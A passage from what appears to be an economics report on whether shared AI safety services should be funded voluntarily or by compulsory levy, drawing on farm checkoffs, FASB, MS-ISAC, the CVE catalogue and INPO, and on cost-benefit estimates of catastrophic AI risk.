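Shrinking membership is a warning sign, but how serious it is depends on what happens to the fee. Suppose the incident service with 600 members divides its $2.4 million annual cost equally among its current members each year. If membership falls to 550, the fee rises to about $4,360. About 564 companies are willing to pay that, so membership starts to recover. But if membership falls below 400, the fee passes $6,000, and each increase drives away more companies until none are left. The scheme would also collapse if its annual cost rose to just over $2.5 million, however many members it started with.

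Companies may also leave because they no longer find the service useful, in which case a levy would only preserve something that few people want. Former members are more likely to be free-riding if they keep using what the body publishes.

Reliance on one payer doesn't prove failure either, since that firm may receive most of the benefit. The trouble in the testing laboratory was that A paid for only as many inspectors as suited A. A useful test is what the service would do with another dollar, and whether the firms that pay nothing would benefit. It also matters whether the service could survive the loss of its main payer.

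Repeated funding gaps are the hardest sign to interpret. A funding drive may fail because firms are hiding how much they would gain, or because the project isn't worth its cost. The firms' own spending can help show which. If ten developers each spend $2 million a year building much the same test, and a shared body could build it for $5 million, they can't plausibly claim that the test is worthless to them. The organiser should also have tried refunds or a members-only service where practical, since a fund that only asked for donations might have succeeded on better terms.

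## What happened when other industries changed how they paid

American egg producers paid into a voluntary fund for eleven years and then voted to make payment compulsory. Other industries have switched from compulsory to voluntary payment, or have replaced taxpayers' money with membership fees. Their records show how real organisations respond to a change in the rules, which experiments with students can only suggest. However, the change often coincided with a scandal, a budget cut or a new regulator, so it is hard to tell how much the method of payment affected the results.

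### Farm promotion in the United States

An advertisement that persuades people to eat more eggs helps every egg producer, including those who didn't pay for it. American farmers fund such advertising through levies called checkoffs, which take a small amount from each unit sold. The National Taxpayers Union's *Nearly $1 Billion in Mandatory Fees on Agricultural Producers*, which argues for reform, traces the modern federal programmes to a 1966 cotton law.

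Many checkoffs began as voluntary schemes. Messer, Kaiser and Schulze (2004), in *Status Quo Bias and Voluntary Contributions*, describe how the American Egg Board charged every producer from 1977 but refunded anyone who sent in a monthly form. The board kept 90.7% of the money it could have collected in the first year, but only 49% by 1987. The next year 84% of producers voted for a levy without refunds, which at an unchanged rate would have roughly doubled the board's income.

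The ballot offered only a compulsory programme or none, so producers who preferred the refundable scheme couldn't vote for it. The result shows that most producers thought the advertising was worth the price, but not that they thought compulsion was the best way to pay for it.

Messer and his colleagues then tried to reproduce the egg board's history with students at Cornell University. In groups of 20, the students played sellers of a fictitious product and paid 25 cents into an advertising fund for each unit they sold. The advertising raised demand in the next round. A seller could get the money back by sending a one-sentence message. Each dollar in the fund earned the group about $4, or 20 cents per seller, so each seller did better individually by asking for a refund.

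Contributions fell from 86.2% of the possible total in the first round to 50.8% in the eleventh, very close to the egg board's figures. When the researchers offered the students the same choice between compulsory contributions and no programme, 92.5% voted for compulsion.

In other sessions, the sellers kept their money unless they chose to send it in. The financial choice was the same, but they gave only 50% at the start and 15.1% by the eleventh round. The egg board's refund form therefore probably did much to maintain its income. A voluntary fund that bills every firm and lets it opt out may raise far more than one that relies on donations, though contributions fell by about 35 percentage points in both versions.

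The researchers also tested a money-back guarantee, under which the advertising went ahead only if at least 70% of sellers left their money in. In *Optimal Institutional Mechanisms for Funding Generic Advertising*, Messer, Schmit and Kaiser (2005) compared three thresholds in a similar experiment. The table gives average producer surplus per round, which is roughly the sellers' combined profit.

| Rule | 2004 experiment | 2005 experiment |
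|---|---|---|
| No advertising | $25.93 | $31.17 |
| Refund on request, no threshold | $63.58 | Not tested |
| Refund on request, 50% threshold | Not tested | $68.21 |
| Refund on request, 70% threshold | $73.25 | $88.96 |
| Refund on request, 90% threshold | Not tested | $75.06 |
| Compulsory payment | $79.96 | $95.17 |

With a 70% threshold, the sellers got about 90% of the gain from compulsory payment in both experiments. Lower thresholds left more room for free riding, and groups often missed higher ones. Groups that voted beforehand on whether to have the scheme reached the 70% threshold 90% of the time, compared with 65% for groups that didn't vote.

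These results depend on how valuable the advertising is. When it returned only $2 per dollar, the researchers estimated that the best threshold was 68% and that groups would reach it less than half the time. The students had also seen the compulsory programme work before they tried the thresholds, which may have made them more willing to pay.

Missing a threshold would also do more harm in practice than in the laboratory, where the students tried again in the next round. Messer, Kaiser and Poe (2006), in *Voluntary Funding for Generic Advertising Using a Provision Point Mechanism*, point out that one failed fundraising drive could close a promotion office that would be expensive to reopen. They designed an experiment with a second, lower threshold that would pay for the office's administration until the next drive.

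The same paper describes how the American cut-flower industry moved from compulsory to voluntary payment. In June 1997, 58% of the industry voted to end the levy for its promotion programme, PromoFlor. A voluntary successor collected money from growers and importers, and annual spending fell from about $4.5 million to $2.5 million. Voluntary payment thus sustained more than half the earlier spending, which fits the weak free-rider hypothesis better than the strong one.

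However, the flower industry had just rejected the levy, so some firms may have stopped paying because they disliked the programme. An evaluation published before the vote had estimated a return of $5.60 per dollar, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep the growers' support. They paid the whole cost while retailers shared the benefit, and many growers thought this was unfair.

### Who estimated the returns

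The 2004 paper lists estimates of producers' return on each dollar of advertising, including 1.8 to 6.7 for eggs, 3.4 for dairy products, 4.8 to 26.2 for pork and 8.3 for soybeans. If these are right, the levies pay for themselves several times over.

Federal law requires the national promotion boards to commission an independent evaluation at least every five years and to pay for it from the levy. So a board chooses the economists whose findings help justify its income. Harry Kaiser, who co-wrote all three papers on the experiments, also wrote or co-wrote the estimates for eggs, dairy products and walnuts. The Cornell institute that published the 2004 paper started with a federal grant, and it wrote in its mission statement that understanding the subject was "crucial to ensuring continued authorization" for the programmes.

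An estimate of 1.8 leaves much less room for optimism than an estimate of 8. Messer, Schmit and Kaiser also acknowledge that some studies found little or no effect on demand, particularly for meat, where producers of different meats advertise against one another.

The estimates also measure only producers' returns, not the gain to society. Part of those returns comes from shoppers, who pay more for every egg, and part may come from farmers who sell other foods. The estimates are also averages, so a programme that earns $4 per dollar overall may earn less than $1 on its last dollar, in which case the levy is too high.

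### Accounting standards and audit oversight

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. From its founding in 1973, it relied on sales of its publications and on gifts, mainly from the large accounting firms, their professional institute and other companies. *No more donations* (Cheney, 2003) reports that gifts fell from $6.6 million in 2001 to $5.3 million in 2002. Publications brought in $14.7 million in 2001 and $13.6 million in 2002, more than twice as much as gifts in each year.

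The drop in gifts is poor evidence of free riding. One of the five biggest donors, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed after a scandal. The institute withheld its usual $2 per member, partly because it thought the board had enough in reserve and partly because a new law discouraged such gifts. The board drew $3.75 million from its reserves that year, so voluntary funding was already falling short, but the coming levy had reduced the gifts.

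The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made public companies fund the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) through an annual fee in proportion to their market value. The aim, according to the SEC's *FASB Accounting Support Fee*, was "an independent, stable source of funding". The worry was that firms using the board's standards could threaten to stop donating if they disliked them. The board accepted no more gifts after 2002, so the levy completely crowded out voluntary contributions.

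| | Under voluntary funding | Under the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Accounting firms, their institute, companies and buyers of publications | Public companies, with part of the budget still coming from other sources |
| Amount | Gifts of $6.6 million in 2001 | Fees of $32.8 million in 2025 |
| Who could put pressure on the board | Large donors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

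Adjusted for inflation, the gifts of 2001 would be worth about $12 million today, so the fee raises well over twice as much. The cost to each company is small. CFO Dive (2026) reports that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, an average of just under $5,000, though the largest paid far more. The fee for 2026 totals about $29 million, 11% less than in 2025, against budgeted expenses of $55.3 million.

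The board still faced pressure under the levy. The SEC has to review the fee each year, and in 2007 its chief accountant's office refused to approve the budget until the board's parent foundation gave the agency more say in appointments, according to *FASB’s Fee Hike Falls Short* (2008). An SEC spokesman denied that the agreement gave the agency any new power.

Audit oversight had a similar history. The accounting profession used to fund a Public Oversight Board, which supervised the profession's reviews of its own firms. In 2000 the SEC requested special reviews of whether large firms were obeying the rules on independence, and the profession refused to pay for them. The board dissolved itself in 2002, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which is funded by a compulsory fee and can inspect and punish auditors.

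Auditors can no longer stop an inquiry by withholding money, but the government can still reduce the overseer's budget. CFO Dive reports that the SEC cut the new board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and its fee by 18.4%, which some observers saw as an attempt to weaken enforcement.

The record supports using a levy to protect a body from the firms it affects, even when those firms are willing to pay. It can't show whether the levy improved company accounts, because the same law, passed shortly after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, also introduced new inspections, new duties for executives and heavier penalties. There was also no comparable group of companies that kept the old system.

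### A cyber-security centre that began charging

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns state and local governments about cyberattacks and helps them respond. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. According to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026), federal support began in 2005 and let members join for free.

In March 2025 the federal government announced a $10 million cut to MS-ISAC's funding. The remaining money, about $27 million according to CBN's *Defunding Local Cyber Defense Network Sparks National Security Warnings*, ran out at the end of September. MS-ISAC introduced membership fees, replacing taxpayers' money with voluntary subscriptions.

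MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day its federal funding ended. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that membership had fallen 70% to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. Those members were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined separately and 2,895 others whose states had paid for them.

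MS-ISAC presents the same period as a success. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee (2026) reports that it passed 5,000 members under the paid model and describes "steady growth". Both accounts can be right, because MS-ISAC lost most of its members when it began charging and then gradually gained paying ones.

Statewide purchases brought in half of the June total. Eleven states had committed to them by February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and fifteen had them by June. These purchases resemble a levy within each state, because state taxpayers cover bodies that might not have subscribed themselves. But a state can stop paying. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that Texas bought coverage for more than 6,000 bodies, but only until November 2026.

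Membership fell much more than the supply of information did. In June MS-ISAC still received data from almost 1,100 intrusion sensors and about 400,000 protected devices, both only slightly fewer than before. The chief executive of its parent organisation told Cybersecurity Dive that its threat information was as good as ever, though he has an incentive to say so because the organisation sells memberships. MS-ISAC also cut staff and automated more of its work.

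The sensors survived partly because most members with sensors were already paying for them. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that federal money paid for only about 200 of more than 1,100 sensors, and that the number bought by members had risen 68% since mid-2021. A sensor is largely a private good because it protects its owner's network, but its data also improves the warnings that everyone receives. This resembles Mancur Olson's idea that a private benefit can help fund a shared one.

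Members left MS-ISAC for different reasons. Washington State, whose departure affected almost 500 local bodies, had a budget deficit. Kentucky decided that membership wasn't worth the price. Thousands of local governments neither paid nor cancelled, and MS-ISAC began removing them, starting with those that used few of its services.

Not every departure should therefore be counted as free riding. Many local governments had little notice of the fees, and some states had already fixed their budgets for the year. Other governments may never have valued the service, even when it was free. The federal cyber-security agency was also shrinking, which may have made MS-ISAC more valuable to some governments but also left them with more services to pay for themselves.

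The clearest drawback was that the fee excluded small towns that couldn't afford it. MS-ISAC gives free or discounted membership to 254 of its 1,592 smallest members. Its parent organization spent about $1 million a month supporting it in 2025 and still pays some subsidies, so it isn't yet clear that membership fees can cover the whole cost.

Federal money has begun to return to MS-ISAC indirectly. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that state and local governments may now spend federal cybersecurity grants on membership. Taxpayers help to pay, but each government decides whether the service is worth buying. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a proposal from Senator Mark Warner to restore direct federal funding.

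### The CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known software flaw a standard number, so that everyone working on it can refer to it the same way. Anybody can use the catalogue for free, and it becomes more useful as more people do, so charging for access would defeat much of its purpose. The non-profit MITRE Corporation manages it with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

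In April 2025 that funding almost expired, but CISA extended the contract for 11 months. The programme never moved to a different payer. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that the agency later promised to keep supporting the programme, but that even the programme's board couldn't see the contract.

Some board members of the CVE program set up a foundation in 2025 to seek money from several sources. A year later, a board member from Intel called the catalogue "the oxygen that we breathe" but said funding was still a large problem, according to IT Brew's *The industry's beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026). Software companies contribute a lot of work, since many of them assign numbers to flaws in their own products, but the central organisation still depended on one government agency for funding.

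The work is growing quickly, partly because AI makes flaws easier to find. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the catalogue published more than 67,000 new records between January and 18 September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). A budget that was adequate in 2020 could therefore be too small now, even without cuts.

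The episode is evidence that tax funding can be fragile, and that users who greatly value a public good may still leave one payer to support it. It doesn't show that the industry would have let the catalogue close, because CISA stepped in quickly and companies had little reason to pay while they expected a government rescue. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. The amendment would make the agency's responsibility clearer, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

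### Nuclear power's voluntary inspectors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Until then, each company answered mainly to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the industry had no common evaluator. INPO began work that December, and its members pay for it through dues.

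INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years and include experienced staff from other companies. They watch people at work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly but leaves the public unable to judge the results. The chief executives of other operators do learn how a plant compares with theirs, so a poor grade is embarrassing.

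No statute requires a company to join INPO, but every American operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs. There are several reasons why leaving would be difficult:

- The NRC requires operators to carry large amounts of property insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, expects its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's grades when it sets premiums.
- The NRC accepts training programmes accredited through INPO as meeting its own requirements. A company that left would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.
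- Under a federal law on nuclear liability, all operators may have to contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. Each therefore has a financial interest in how well the others run theirs.

The insurer can enforce payment without working out what INPO is worth to each company, because operators must have insurance and the insurer can refuse to cover them or charge them more. The British light dues work in much the same way.

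INPO's effect on the industry's safety record is hard to isolate. The record improved greatly, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns than in 1980, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. Every company belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of what INPO could do alone, because the plant's owner gave way only after the regulator had closed it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's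 management, and the company's top executives soon left.

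## Weighing the gain from compulsion against its cost

A voluntary scheme can fall well short of what its founders wanted, as INPO found at Peach Bottom. But a compulsory scheme has costs that a voluntary one avoids, so the choice depends on which has the greater net benefit.

### The test

Compulsion is worthwhile if

V(m) − (1 + λ)C(m) − A > V(v) − C(v)

V is the total benefit of the service and C is its cost; m marks the compulsory arrangement and v the best voluntary one. λ (lambda) is the excess burden per dollar raised, and A is the cost of collecting and enforcing the levy. The right-hand side has no excess burden because firms that pay willingly have no reason to change their behaviour to avoid paying.

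In the example of the two developers, the incident office costs $13 million and is equally likely to be worth $4 million or $10 million to each. Under compulsion, the average benefit is $12 million and the average cost is $9.75 million, for a net gain of $2.25 million. Under the best voluntary scheme, the average benefit is $9.90 million and the average cost is $7.80 million, for a net gain of $2.10 million. Compulsion therefore adds $0.15 million but has to raise an average of $9.75 million. An excess burden of about 1.5% of the money raised would cancel the gain, even if collection cost nothing.

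The table repeats the calculation for larger groups, with the cost at $6.5 million per firm as before. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Firms | Net gain, best voluntary scheme | Net gain, compulsion | Average amount raised | Excess burden at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 9.75 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.53 | 4.06 | 16.25 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3.85 | 6.81 | 40.5 | 7.3% |
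| 20 | 2.57 | 11.81 | 97.3 | 9.5% |
| 100 | Almost none | 50.6 | 621 | 8.1% |

With very many firms, the voluntary scheme achieves nothing, and compulsion's gain of 0.50 per firm disappears at an excess burden of about 7.7%. (The figure is a little higher for 20 firms because a group of that size sometimes turns out to have few high values, and it then saves money by not opening the office.)

If the excess burden were 10%, compulsion would fail the test in every row, including the one where voluntary payment provides almost nothing. The collapse of a voluntary scheme is therefore not enough to justify a levy. The service must also be worth more than its own cost, the excess burden and the cost of collection combined. An office worth 7 that costs 6.50 leaves little room for these extra costs, whereas one worth twice its cost could bear an excess burden of almost 100%.

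### Excess burden

A levy causes an excess burden when people give up something worthwhile to avoid paying it. For example, suppose developers sell $100 billion of AI services a year, and a levy of 0.05% on those sales raises $50 million. If developers pass the levy on to customers, and a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2%, customers buy about $100 million less. The purchases they give up were worth only slightly more to them than the old price. If that price just covered the cost of serving them, society loses on average half the levy on each lost sale, or $25,000 in total, which is 0.05% of the money raised.

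λ is about ½ × e × t, where t is the rate of the levy and e is the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. Doubling the rate doubles both the number of lost sales and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples while revenue only doubles. This is why economists usually think a low levy on a broad base causes little loss for the revenue it raises.

The formula can badly understate the burden if prices are well above the cost of serving another customer. Developers may need such a margin to recover the high cost of training a model. If they keep $30 of every $100 in sales after the cost of serving the customer, the $100 million of lost sales also costs society $30 million. The excess burden λ is then roughly e × (margin + t/2), or about 60% however low the rate. At 60%, none of the groups in the table would gain from compulsion.

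A fixed annual fee avoids most of this problem because it does not rise with sales, so developers have no reason to raise their prices. It could still lead a small developer to leave the market or stay out of it.

The burden of a levy could also be negative. If AI use imposes risks on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, a levy that slightly reduces that use prevents some harm. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) raises but leaves open the question of whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run models, and spend the revenue on safety research. The answer would depend on whether the harm prevented was worth more than the computing lost.

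An analyst estimating λ for a proposed levy therefore needs to know how the levy will affect prices, how much sales will respond, how large the margin is, and how much harm the lost sales would have caused. Because some of these figures will be guesses, it also helps to find the value of λ at which the levy stops being worthwhile and judge whether the true value could plausibly be that high.

### Collection and enforcement

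Billing a handful of frontier developers costs little, but billing thousands of companies that deploy their models may cost a lot compared with what each company pays, especially if nobody has a list of them.

In the example of 1,000 companies sharing an incident service, an equal levy of $2,400 produced a net gain $800,000 larger than membership at $4,000. If finding, billing and pursuing all 1,000 companies costs $500,000 more than running the membership scheme, $300,000 of that advantage remains, and an excess burden of 12.5% of levy revenue would eliminate it. An extra collection cost of $800 per company would eliminate the whole advantage by itself. Collection costs should include the time that companies spend on forms and disputes as well as the collector's own expenses.

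A should cover only the extra cost of compulsion, because voluntary schemes also spend money, sometimes heavily, on sending bills, recruiting members and chasing late payers.

### Buying too much

Under a voluntary scheme, people seldom buy far too much of a service, because someone has to think each addition is worth paying for. An authority that can impose a levy can keep buying more after the payers would have stopped.

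In the testing laboratory, the firms had a combined net gain of $315,000 when A paid for two inspectors, and five inspectors would raise it to $450,000. If the authority hires a sixth, who costs $100,000 and is worth $55,000, the gain falls to $405,000, which is still more than the firms had when A paid. If it also hires a seventh, whose work turns out to be worth nothing, the gain falls to $305,000, and the firms would have been better off leaving A to pay. Even without counting any excess burden, this levy is therefore better than voluntary provision only if the authority's misjudgement is small.

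Officials may misjudge because they lack information, an objection Silva traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that governments do not know people's preferences. In Silva's model, the advantage shifts towards a central planner as the number of possible sizes of the service increases, because contributors have more opportunity to cut their own payments. A levy is therefore easier to defend for a testing programme that can be any size than for a single project that either happens or doesn't.

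Waiting for evidence can also improve the result. In an earlier example, the average value of an incident office was 8.20 per firm if serious incidents became common and 5.80 if they stayed rare, while the cost was 6.50. If the two outcomes are equally likely and the authority opens the office regardless, the average gain is 0.50 per firm. If it can wait and open the office only when incidents become common, the average gain rises to 0.85 per firm, and the authority raises half as much money on average. The gain then disappears at an excess burden of about 26%, up from 7.7%. But waiting is harmful if the office was needed to handle the first serious incident.

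### When a majority decides

Industries often put a levy to a vote, as the egg producers did. A vote shows how many firms expect to gain but not how much each expects to gain or lose.

A majority can approve a service that costs more than it is worth. For example, five firms vote on a service that costs 30, of which each would pay 6. The service is worth 8 to three of them and nothing to the other two. The three gain 2 each and vote for it, while the other two lose 6 each. The service passes even though it is worth only 24 in total. A majority can also reject a service that is worth more than it costs. If the service were worth 5 to three firms and 12 to the other two, it would be worth 39 in total, but the three would each lose 1 and vote it down. Requiring four votes out of five would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

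The danger increases if the majority can also decide who pays. The first three firms could charge the other two 15 each and pay nothing themselves. They would then vote for even a service worth only 1 to each of them.

Valvassori Bolgȇ (2026), in *Mechanism Design by a Politician*, analyses a similar situation in which how much each person values the public good is hidden. One member of a group proposes how much of the good to provide and what everyone will pay, and the proposal binds the whole group if enough members vote for it. The proposer has to leave only her supporters at least as well off as they would be if it failed. If she doesn't need honest answers from the rest, she does best to pick her supporters at random and charge everyone else the maximum.

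If the proposer needs honest answers from everyone, her choice of supporters depends on what would happen without her proposal. When the group would otherwise have very little of the good, she recruits those who value it most. In some other cases she recruits both those who value it most and those who value it least, and the people in the middle bear the loss. So the firms that oppose a levy are not always those with the least use for the service.

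A large majority is still useful evidence if the shares are fixed before the vote. Since 84% of egg producers voted for their levy, it would have harmed producers overall only if the average opponent lost more than about five times what the average supporter gained. This assumes producers judged their interests correctly and leaves out people who had no vote, such as shoppers.

The test adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so a levy can pass even if half the industry is worse off.

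### Crowding out

A levy may also replace money that firms were already giving, and in theory it can replace all of it. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that redistributing income among people who all contribute to a public good does not change how much of the good they provide. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended this result and used it to study how far government provision crowds out private gifts.

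Suppose two developers have $12 million each to divide between their own work and a shared testing service. Each wants its spending on its own work to equal their combined spending on the service. Without a levy, each gives $4 million and keeps $8 million, so the service gets $8 million.

Now a law takes $3 million from each developer and spends it on the service. Each developer cuts its gift from $4 million to $1 million to return to the position it preferred, so the service still gets $8 million. If the law takes $5 million from each, the gifts stop but can't go below zero, so the service gets $10 million. The levy raises the service's funding only by the amount that exceeds the original gifts.

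Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. The amount of the service that a contributor wants depends on its own wealth plus what the others give. Let fᵢ(G) be the value of that sum at which contributor i wants exactly G. Adding up over k contributors gives

(total wealth of the contributors) + (k − 1)G = f₁(G) + f₂(G) + … + fₖ(G)

Only total wealth appears in the equation, so moving money among the contributors can't change G. In the example, fᵢ(G) is 2G, and 24 + G = 4G gives G = 8. A levy on the contributors that goes entirely to the service doesn't change the equation either, as long as each of them still wants to give more than the levy takes.

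Neutrality fails when the levy falls on firms that gave nothing, because they can't offset it by giving less. Faias and colleagues describe a case with one contributor and two free riders. Taking $1 from each free rider and giving both dollars to the contributor makes the contributor richer, so it contributes more. If the extra service is worth more than $1 to each free rider, all three are better off. Faias and colleagues also cite work by James Andreoni showing that in a large group only the richest member contributes, so most firms in an industry may give nothing.

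Even then, a levy has to be large enough to increase the total amount of the good. In the testing laboratory, A's demand for inspectors doesn't depend on its wealth. A charge of $200,000 on B and C would pay for two inspectors, but A would stop hiring its own two. The laboratory would have the same number of inspectors as before, with B and C paying for them instead of A.

Crowding out also makes the excess burden harder to justify. The benefit of a fifth inspector only just covers the cost, so with any excess burden the laboratory should hire four. Going from two inspectors to four adds $135,000 in net benefit. If A keeps paying for two, the levy has to raise only $200,000, and it is worthwhile with an excess burden of up to 67.5% of the revenue. If A stops paying, the levy has to raise $400,000, and the limit falls to about 34%.

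Theory gives less guidance when firms don't know how much the others value the good. Barbieri and Malueg show that in this case, each dollar of public provision can displace less than, exactly or more than a dollar of gifts. Companies may also give for their reputation, and a levy is a poor substitute because paying it doesn't earn the same praise.

### Experiments with a compulsory minimum

Experiments usually find that crowding out is substantial but incomplete. Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2014) report in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* that Andreoni measured crowding out of about 70% in a 1993 laboratory experiment. They also cite estimates based on real donations, which are about 30% for charitable giving and about 50% for gifts to non-profit organisations.

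Keser and her colleagues tested whether the design of a minimum contribution matters. In groups of four, one student received 10 tokens per round, two received 15 and one received 20. Each token put into the common pot returned half a token's value to every member. Some groups had no minimum. Each of the other groups had to contribute at least 24 tokens in total, divided among its members in one of three ways. The table gives averages over the first 20 of 25 rounds.

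| Minimum from members with 10 / 15 / 20 tokens | Group's total contribution | Crowding out | Share given of the tokens left after the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | – | 60.6% |
| 6 / 6 / 6 (equal amounts) | 38.7 | 90.2% | 40.8% |
| 4 / 6 / 8 (equal percentages) | 40.2 | 83.8% | 45.1% |
| 2 / 6 / 10 (rising percentages) | 44.7 | 65.0% | 57.6% |

Only the minimum set at a higher percentage for richer members raised total contributions by a statistically significant amount compared with no minimum. With only ten groups under each rule, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

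The crowding-out percentages also exaggerate people's reaction to the minimum. Zero crowding out would have required contributions of 60.4 tokens (36.4 plus 24), but each group had only 60. The last column is a better guide to people's willingness to contribute, which the rising minimum hardly reduced. For a levy on developers, this is modest evidence for charging large firms a higher percentage, at least if some voluntary funding is supposed to continue.

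The size of the minimum contribution can matter too. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Beijing each received 20 tokens and faced either no minimum or a minimum of 2 or 7. With a minimum of 2, the average contribution hardly changed, from 7.58 to 7.69. With a minimum of 7, it rose from 8.44 to 10.92.

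The low minimum failed because it made generous people less generous. Among people who had given more than 2 tokens with no minimum, the average contribution fell from 10.76 to 9.10. Under the high minimum, the average among people who had already given more than 7 fell only from 12.40 to 12.00, which could be due to chance. In both cases, people who had given little gave more than the rule required. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people may treat the minimum as a signal of how much is appropriate. If so, a very small levy could do more harm than a substantial one by making a small payment look sufficient.

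A second experiment, in which group members chose whether to have a minimum contribution, gave broadly similar results. But a company's finance department is less likely than a student to give more than the law requires, so a mandatory minimum may come closer to crowding out all voluntary giving by firms, as the FASB's levy did.

If each dollar raised carries an excess burden of 10 cents and crowding out is 65%, each net additional dollar spent on the service carries an excess burden of about 29 cents. If crowding out is 90%, the burden is about a dollar.

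### A small reduction in a very large risk

The main benefit of a shared safety body may be a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would kill a great many people. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, and very little of it goes to the firms that would pay the levy.

The standard method multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the lives at stake. Jones notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that $100,000 would justify spending roughly 5% to 10% of income a year if the money removed the whole risk.

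Jones then models a case in which spending can remove only part of the extinction risk. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction over a decade. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, and it is at least 1% in 65.1% of them. In 33.1% it is zero, generally because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

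The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The units appear to be mismatched. The model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. If the units matched, the first dollar spent in the baseline would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their results are probably too high as well.

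That correction doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful. The baseline's assumption about how well money reduces risk is a guess about economy-wide spending, and the first $100 million might do far more good per dollar. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact number. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They don't rely on longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future, because it could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Jones's baseline also ignores future generations. Including one future generation as large as today's population raises his figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

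For a single body, it is more useful to calculate how much risk it would have to remove to justify its cost. Suppose it costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the body would justify its cost if it reduced the chance of all of them dying by one in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline assumption, $1 billion would reduce that chance by only about one in eight million.

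Nobody can measure a change that small, and almost any optimistic guess would exceed it. The estimate becomes easier to challenge if the analyst divides it into steps:

1. The risk over the decade is 1%.
2. One tenth of that risk comes from dangers that tests could reveal in time.
3. When such a danger exists, there is a 20% chance that this body finds it and nobody else does.
4. There is a 25% chance that its warning prevents the disaster.

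Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of one in 20,000, worth $170 billion. If each of the last three figures were ten times smaller, the reduction would be one in 20 million, worth $170 million, and the body would not be worth its $1 billion cost. People who disagree about the result can at least identify which step they dispute.

The third step compares the levy with the voluntary alternative. If the developers' own staff or an institute funded by gifts would have found the same danger, finding it should not count as a benefit of the levy. With stakes this high, this comparison matters much more than the excess burden, since even a 10% burden would add only $100 million to the cost. The gain from compulsion could also be negative, because a developer that passed a compulsory test might cut back its own testing, which could raise the overall risk.

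These calculations can justify spending without justifying a levy on developers. If nearly all the benefit goes to the public, general taxation may be a fairer way to fund it. The case for charging a developer is stronger if its model creates part of the danger than if it merely benefits from a service, partly because the charge may discourage it from creating some of that risk.

It helps to count the ordinary benefits first, such as preventing break-ins, frauds and failures of AI systems. These happen often enough to leave records, and a body that prevents enough of them may cover its cost without any estimate of extinction risk. If these benefits don't cover the cost, a legislature could fund the body for a few years and count the serious faults it finds that the developers' own testers missed.

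## Whether an unwilling firm may be made to pay

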